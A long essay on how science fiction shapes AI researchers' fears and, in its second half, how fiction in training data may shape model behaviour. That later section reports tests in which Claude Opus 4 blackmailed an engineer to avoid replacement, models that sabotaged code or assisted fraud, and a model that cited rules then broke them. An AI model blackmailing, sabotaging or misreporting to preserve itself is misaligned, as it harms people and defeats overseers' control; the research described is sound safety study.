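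| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Forming a community | A large British research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Explaining research | Researchers mention *The Terminator* to show how little their work resembles it |
| Ethical thinking | Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* helped one researcher become more self-conscious about ethics |
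| Picturing future societies | Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels and the life of the Bloomsbury group |

Asimov and Banks each appear under more than one role. One researcher took the names of the communal areas as a sign that she should read both. Dillon thought such a shared reading list might help some people enter the field and keep others out, especially if white Anglo-American men wrote most of the books on it, as the interviews suggested.

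The table shows less direct borrowing than the critics might expect. The researcher who mentioned *Neuromancer* said the novel had not supplied the team's research ideas. Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rarely as clear as they look. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction with the idea. In one of her better examples, Marvin Minsky, inspired by the space elevator in Clarke's fiction, spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

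Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is. If five of them had said a novel led them into AI, the true share among all AI researchers in Britain could be anything from about 9 to 49 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the twenty were a random sample. Dillon's summary doesn't indicate that the sample was random, and people who agree to an interview about their leisure reading may well read more than their colleagues. The study also had no comparison group. Many people read Asimov as teenagers and went into other fields, so a roboticist who remembers Asimov fondly can't be sure that the stories influenced their choice of career.

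An American project has the same limits. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* describes fourteen interviews about career choice at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The researchers coded each interview separately before comparing results, which reduces the risk that one researcher's hopes will shape the findings but doesn't correct for who was interviewed. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called their own study a pilot and asked for larger ones.

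It is also hard to settle the dispute with the British study because the people Dillon describes worked on subjects such as networks, robots and emotion recognition. Finding out where the fear of superintelligence came from would require interviewing people who have that fear, along with colleagues who don't.

### The Culture and the people who admire it

The Scottish novelist Iain Banks began publishing his Culture series in 1987. Jeff Bezos of Amazon cites the series as an influence, according to Nautilus. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and an AI company, named three of SpaceX's floating landing platforms after starships in the books. He has also tweeted that he is "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks".

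The Culture is a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats. It has no money and hardly any laws. Machines do all the necessary work, and people live for centuries and spend their time on games, art, love affairs and parties. Banks mostly took the Minds' kindness for granted and was more interested in what people would do with themselves under such machines.

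His fullest answer is in *Look to Windward* (2000). A composer asks the Mind that runs his habitat whether it could write music as good as his. It could, and he wonders why he should bother composing. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain for days and finds a party at the top who flew there for a picnic. The climber still had the experience of climbing. On this view, people can be obsolete as producers and still have reasons to do things, since part of the value of an activity lies in doing it.

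This works for music and mountain climbing, but less well for activities that people take up for the sake of the result. A surgeon who knows that a machine would save more of her patients cannot decently keep operating just because she enjoys it. Banks saw some of the difficulty. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's best games player is bored until he gets a task that matters, in a distant empire that chooses its ruler through a game. But agents of the Culture have manipulated him into going and hidden the trip's real purpose from him, so he is useful only as a tool in their plan. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first book in the series, goes further and fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines.

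Musk and Banks disagree about property. Billionaires have no place in Banks's utopia except in its most backward parts, as Nautilus points out. Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, calls the Culture a socialist utopia and finds it ironic that Musk borrows from it. Musk can consistently like Banks's machines and reject his economics, and he could argue that private companies are the quickest way to the abundance Banks described. But the Culture is a utopia partly because nobody owns a Mind, and a superintelligence controlled by the company that built it would belong to shareholders. For such a machine to lead to something like the Culture, its owners would have to use it for everyone's benefit or let it stop taking their orders.

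Other borrowings are smaller. The title of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, echoes a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which people return to nature while machines watch over them. Readers can tell from the title what sort of future Amodei wants them to picture, but not where he got his reasons for expecting it.

Such people may owe fiction much less than they claim. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told Nautilus that she didn't think science fiction had influenced the billionaires at all, and that they claim its influence to seem clever. She thought blaming a book was a way to dodge responsibility for a choice. Cory Doctorow was nearly as doubtful. He had heard people boast of having built the utopia of *Neuromancer*, which is not a utopia, and wondered whether they had read it. If Jemisin is right, Musk's tweet is evidence of how he wishes to appear,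 and critics who use it to explain his conduct are taking him too much at his word.

### Stross, and the ideology with seven names

In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying...*, published in Scientific American, Stross argues that the men who run the technology industry are spending fortunes on inventions they read about in their teens. His examples are Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Bezos's preference for giant orbital habitats, Peter Thiel's support for research into AI and life extension, and the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*.

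Stross argues that the inventions carry political assumptions. American science fiction grew out of the magazine that Hugo Gernsback founded in 1926, which combined faith in technology with business success and the conquest of new frontiers. John W. Campbell, who wrote the stories about self-improving machines and then edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971, was a racist whose taste shaped the genre. Later writers, among whom Stross includes himself, recycled earlier work because they earned their living by entertaining readers who knew what they liked. He writes that any foresight in the result is "strictly coincidental". He quotes a joke by the game designer Alex Blechman about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

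The argument is persuasive about the Metaverse, whose name comes from the novel, but weaker elsewhere. The orbital habitats, for example, came from what Stross himself calls "1970s plans" rather than from a novel. More importantly, he is criticizing people who read a warning and built the thing anyway. Someone who reads *Colossus* and concludes that nobody should give a computer sole control of nuclear weapons has read it much as Stross would wish. His complaint therefore applies more to AI companies than to people who ask them to stop. It applies to the latter only if they also tried to build superintelligence, as Yudkowsky did when he set up an institute in 2000 to build it quickly.

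Stross bases his account of the underlying ideology on the work of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism began with the Russian religious thinker Nikolai Fyodorov, who speculated about immortality and the settlement of space. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. In Stross's summary of their case, these movements are separate but overlap, and they share a vision of space colonies, immortality and salvation by technology. He adds that this vision flatters the rich, because it lets them treat the suffering of people alive now as less urgent than the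 splendid future they are building.

The history gives this some support. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg all argued on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, so people in several of these movements did know one another. But they disagreed about a great deal, including how fast AI would improve and whether one machine would pull ahead. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* warns that it is misleading to treat AI researchers, or even transhumanists, as sharing one set of beliefs. A list of seven overlapping movements makes that mistake easy, because it groups a woman who gives to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice with a man who wants to be uploaded, though the two may have few beliefs in common.

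### Why a bad origin is not a refutation

The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because measurements support it, whether or not he had the dream.

The reply is correct, but the origin of a belief can still matter to someone whose only evidence is that other people hold it. Suppose a reader gives the danger from superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of being real, and then learns that many researchers believe in it. She assumes that they would be three times as likely to believe in it if it were real, which raises her estimate to 25 per cent. She then discovers that they took the belief from novels at fifteen and never examined it. Since they would have believed it either way, their opinion is not evidence,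 and her estimate should return to 10 per cent. It should not fall further, because the origin of their belief is not evidence against the danger.

If the researchers also have an argument, she can examine that instead. The main arguments about self-improvement, goals, shutdown and misstated instructions can all be stated without a story, and their doubtful premises are about machines. Many people also came to the subject by routes that had little to do with fictional robots. Wiener started from a checkers program and the economics of a factory, and Omohundro from the theory of rational choice. Even a hostile critic, Grba (2025), writes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, based *Human Compatible* (2019) mainly on how efficiently AI programs pursue fixed objectives that people give them.

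Nobody can show that fiction never influenced such people, since almost everyone has seen a dangerous robot in a film. But the reply requires only that the reasons they give hold up without appeal to fiction.

The broadest statement of the critics' case is a paper by Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, who presented it at a conference in Dundee and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can supply forecasts, because it is drama for popular consumption. He also fears that its appeal makes people accept certain concepts whether or not they are valid.

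Grba's direct attack on the arguments is less successful. He objects that a program designed to pursue a set goal has no reason to invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. According to him, Bostrom assumes that intelligent beings tend to dominate because natural selection made people and animals that way. But the argument is that machines would seek power as a means, because it is useful for almost any goal, and Yudkowsky had insisted in 2001 that an AI would lack the instincts that evolution gave to people. Grba is refuting a film plot instead of his opponents' argument, which is a little unfair to them, though the film plot is what most people have in mind.

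His stronger objections are that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do in far more detail than how anyone would create one, that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, and that forecasters cannot check their methods against past cases of an event that has never happened. These objections are serious whether or not the field borrowed from science fiction, and they apply to confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

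### Whether fiction chooses the dangers

The reply about where the ideas came from does not answer the complaint about which risks get attention. Suppose a town faces ten equally serious hazards, and its engineers study only the two that films have made famous. Their reports may all be sound, but the town will still be badly prepared for the other eight. Likewise, every argument about superintelligence could be valid while the people making them overlook a worse danger that is less suited to film. *Echoes of myth and magic* suggests that fiction shifts the probabilities people collectively assign to different scenarios.

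Grba thinks something like this has happened. He complains that scholars of existential risk, who study threats to the survival of humanity, prefer to contemplate AI over calamities for which there is plenty of data. He also cites the $412,537,862 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted for research on AI risk between 2012 and 2024. That is a little over $30 million a year, a large sum for a small academic field. But governments spend so much more on climate change or nuclear weapons that the grants can't have taken much money from those causes. They could more easily have drawn students and journalists away from the harm that existing AI systems do, which is closer to Grba's real concern.

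In a note, he excludes AI safety research from his criticism because, he says, it deals with present problems of designing and controlling reliable systems. Elsewhere he says that existential risk studies are popular among AI safety researchers. Both statements are probably true, so it is hard to say how much of the field he is criticising.

The best recent evidence about attention comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), for which Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, in two rounds between 2021 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. This separates what students imagine from what they expect, a distinction the critics usually don't make.

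Students found bad futures easy to describe. They mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third of them used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know the rest. One answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better hospitals and more security, and few students could think of a story to help. They did not usually expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

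So fiction seems to have affected what these students could picture much more than what they believed. If researchers are similar, critics have some reason to worry about which scenarios they choose to study, but less reason to think they treat films as forecasts. Researchers may differ, though, because they spend their working lives on the subject and have other sources of ideas. The shortage of good futures may also help explain why Banks, who described one in detail, is so popular with people who build AI.

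A direct test would compare safety researchers who grew up on science fiction with similarly trained colleagues who did not, to see whether the two groups rank the dangers differently. But a group without exposure to science fiction might be impossible to find. Of the 60 students, 45 said that they did not like it, yet its images came up across the interviews. Another approach would be to ask specialists in engineering accidents, who have no stake in AI, to list the ways powerful software could do serious harm, and to compare their list with the topics safety researchers study. Large gaps would support the critics, particularly if the dangers that researchers don't study were the boring ones.

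Grba, drawing on earlier critics, notes that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy countries. When people with similar backgrounds agree on the most important danger, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their backgrounds differed. This is a reason to include a wider range of people, who might still count it as a danger and add several more.

### Who gains from the warnings

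The last complaint is about money and power. Grba finds it telling that leading AI companies warn about the dangers of their own technology. They say not every company can be trusted to build advanced AI safely, so only prominent ones with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. He thinks this would give them even more influence over policy and even less accountability, while their most advanced work stays secret. He adds that engineers who believe they are building something catastrophic should expect questions about their professional ethics. The companies would probably give the convenient answer that somebody worse would build it otherwise, which is Vinge's old argument about competition.

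The complaint that companies profit from fear of AI doesn't depend on whether an idea holds up without its fictional examples. It also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Smoke alarm makers profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Turing, Wiener and Good gave their warnings before there was an AI industry to profit from them, so companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. It remains possible, and is more plausible, that they made use of an existing worry.

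Evidence could help separate sincere warnings from self-serving ones. Companies that only want protection from competitors would probably support rules that burden small rivals and oppose rules that slow their own work, so their lobbying on particular bills is more informative than their public statements. It would also help to know whether researchers who take no money from AI companies, or from donors who own shares in them, reach similar estimates of the danger.

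Companies can also gain from the opposite argument. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on robots and AI in science fiction, describes what the media scholar Jenny Kitzinger called a science fiction "alibi". Kitzinger, who had interviewed scientists and policymakers, argued in 2010 that scientists blame films for public fear of a technology. This lets them dismiss the fear without a proper debate, even though nobody knows quite how the films affect what people think. The same scientists are happy to say that science fiction inspired them. An AI company that wants fewer rules can use the alibi by telling a legislator that the danger she asks about comes from *The Terminator*.

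## Science fiction in the training data of AI models, 2022 to 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's testers gave its model Claude Opus 4 a role in an invented company, along with information that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in most of these tests, though the testers had left it only two real options, blackmail or going offline. In May 2026, Anthropic blamed the behaviour on internet writing in which AIs are evil and want to keep themselves running, according to Euronews (2026). If that is right, fiction has influenced AI systems directly.

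### How a story could turn into conduct

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. Predicting a story well requires some grasp of what its characters want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author and the assistant that answers users to one of the author's characters. In their view, post-training, in which the developer demonstrates or rewards the answers it wants, refines this character rather than building a new one. They do not claim the idea is original, and they cite versions of it from 2022.

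The worry about fiction follows in four steps:

1. In much of the text that has an AI as a character, the AI deceives people, resists shutdown or seizes power.
2. A prompt tells the model that it is an AI and puts it in a situation like one of those plots.
3. The model continues the text as such a character would.
4. If the model can send emails or run programs, its continuation has effects outside the story.

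Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose a prompt leaves the model undecided between a dutiful assistant, who blackmails people 2 per cent of the time, and a film villain, who does so 80 per cent of the time. If the villain has a weight of 30 per cent, the chance of blackmail is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 25 per cent.

It falls to about 6 with a weight of 5 per cent. A developer could lower the weight by changing the stories in the training data or by improving post-training.

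There is good evidence that a description alone can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The researchers' evidence about fictional villains is weaker. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would have rewarded that goal, so it almost certainly came from something the model had read. But the researchers had introduced the idea of a secret goal, and the model only had to fill in what it was. AIs that make paperclips are also best known from philosophers' thought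 experiments, so the source may have been writing about AI safety rather than a novel.

### Pretraining with more and fewer bad examples

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, then ran what they describe as the first controlled study. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial models. The main comparison was between four models that differed in what they had read about AI:

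- One read ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove nearly all discussion of AI, including villains like HAL 9000. This affected about 9 per cent of the pretraining text.
- A third read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs that misbehave, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs that behave well under pressure.

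The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a bad one that would help an AI keep or gain power. One question, which came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself, was about how the model would design its own successor. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them. This table shows how often each model chose the bad action, including another model given the bad examples only in the last 9 per cent of its pretraining.

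| What the model read | Matched questions | Held-back questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added bad examples late | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Added good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The training data clearly affected the models' behaviour, and the good examples had the largest effect. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is a shift from a slight preference for good behaviour to no preference. The rise also disappears on the held-back questions. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so they can't say how much of a six-point difference is due to chance. The bad examples added late in training are more worrying,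 because the model trained on them chose the bad action well over half the time on both sets of questions.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fiction. The filter removed news reports and safety research as well as stories about HAL, and the synthetic documents included research papers and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues did test favourable fiction separately, using public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and another set of stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the documents written to match the questions. The researchers suggest this is because most of the text in a story is about scenery, plot and other characters. The same would be true of a frightening novel, so fiction may do less harm per word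 than an essay explaining why an AI would deceive its makers.

### Whether the effect survives later training

The last column of the table gives the results after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The good examples still helped. The model given the late bad examples still chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model did.

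However, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining now behaved better than both the ordinary model and the one trained on almost nothing about AI. Bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it, but Tice and colleagues admit that they have no clear explanation. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning (rewarding a model when it succeeds at a task), which commercial developers rely on heavily.

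Two later studies included reinforcement learning and reached different results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. They then rewarded harmless behaviour, and the model kept its advantage over one that had not been trained on the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to break the effect. Their models had to choose ships for trading runs, either by a charter of fair rules or by profit. A model of about 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens, or pieces of words, about dispatchers who follow the charter. The researchers then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter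 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in a smaller model. When that model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper ship anyway.

The two studies are compatible because Anthropic's rewards favoured the same conduct as its documents, while Baines and colleagues used later training that was ambiguous or favoured something else. The documents a model is trained on seem to matter most where later training leaves a question open, and a few contrary examples can outweigh a great many of them. The charter experiment did not involve stories about AI, but it gives a reason to doubt that even a large number of novels could outweigh rewards for the opposite behaviour.

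### Stories or rewards

The rival explanation is that models misbehave because training rewarded it. A developer who rewards finished tasks may also reward undetected cheating, and a model trained this way might learn to get around obstacles, including people, even if its training data contained no stories about HAL. If this is the main cause, misconduct should increase with that kind of training and often be mundane, whereas if stories are the main cause, it should depend on what the model was trained on and which character it adopts.

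Tice and colleagues showed that a model can choose bad actions in multiple-choice questions without being trained with rewards, because their models did so before any post-training. They did not test how much rewards would increase this tendency, and choosing a bad answer in a quiz is very different from blackmailing an engineer.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of Claude 4's blackmail in a test: faulty rewards in the safety training, bad behaviour learned in the rest of the training, and gaps in the safety training that let the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favoured the third explanation, because most of the safety training had consisted of conversations without the tools that the model could use in the test. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story, and that it most likely got its expectations of AIs from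 science fiction.

They offer three pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. Training on favourable stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Finally, models improved during reinforcement learning, although they should have got worse if faulty rewards had caused the bad behaviour.

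This supports the idea that the model fell back on its reading, but it doesn't show that science fiction was the reading responsible, because good stories could also correct a habit that came from somewhere else. The model could have learned blackmail from ordinary thrillers, in which a character who learns of an affair and is about to lose everything often uses the secret. The reinforcement learning in the experiment also rewarded only harmlessness, so the experiment is reasonable evidence against faulty safety rewards as a cause but provides little evidence about the second cause, training for other abilities.

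In its short public statement, Anthropic blamed only internet text, but in its technical post it also blamed gaps in its own safety training. The explanation in the post is better supported and less flattering to the company.

Later misconduct does not fit the film plots very well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Sabotage is common in fiction, but mislabelling is an unlikely subject for a film. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AIs that want to survive and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. Even if that is true, a model can still learn from the tales.

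Stories and rewards could also work together. A model trained to write insecure code may go on to express a wish to harm humans, apparently because a person who secretly plants flaws in software is likely to be malicious in other ways. The same training does not have this effect when the instructions ask for insecure code. When the effect does occur, the reward starts the bad behaviour, and what the model has read about villains determines how far it spreads.

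A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected both explanations. He argued that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because seeking power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any plan. This is Omohundro's argument, and it would apply even to a capable planner that had never read a story. It explains less well why changing the AI's name would change its behaviour.

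### Removing the villains or writing better characters

Developers could filter stories about hostile AI out of the training data. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problem examples, and notes that the filter would also have to remove Transformer's own article. Another method keeps the stories but labels them as good or bad examples, so that a model can learn to recognise a bad example without copying it.

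The main objection to filtering is that it removes knowledge of the risks. A model that has never read about deceptive AI would be little help to a researcher looking for deception, and it might not recognise a dangerous choice when it met one. Many of the examples of good behaviour that Tice and colleagues used have to mention a harmful action, because they show an AI considering it and rejecting it. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues for a narrower filter that removes discussions of the security measures people use against AIs. A hostile model would then have to work out for itself how to get round them, and would be more likely to make a mistake. This filter would leave science fiction such as *2001* in the training data but remove some of the research on catching hostile AIs.

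Fiction can still affect a model after stories about evil AI are filtered out of its training data. *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, in Scientific American, describes an MIT study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot behaved as they expected. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, points out that a user can present a break-in as a drama and the model may play along.

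The alternative is to write favourable stories about AI. Anthropic calls HAL 9000 and the Terminator "concerning baggage" for an AI and wants developers to put better role models into training data. The *AI 2027* team suggested giving a model "one million stories of AIs behaving well", and an "AI fiction publishing house" received a $5,000 grant to explore the idea.

Results so far are mixed. Fiction had little effect on Tice's small models, but Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories to their other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and many depicted events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know which of these features mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

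A model may also improve only in the situations people test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. This objection applies less to favourable stories unrelated to the test, but somebody still has to check what the model does as well as what it says. Baines's two models endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, though one of them usually ignored it when choosing a ship.
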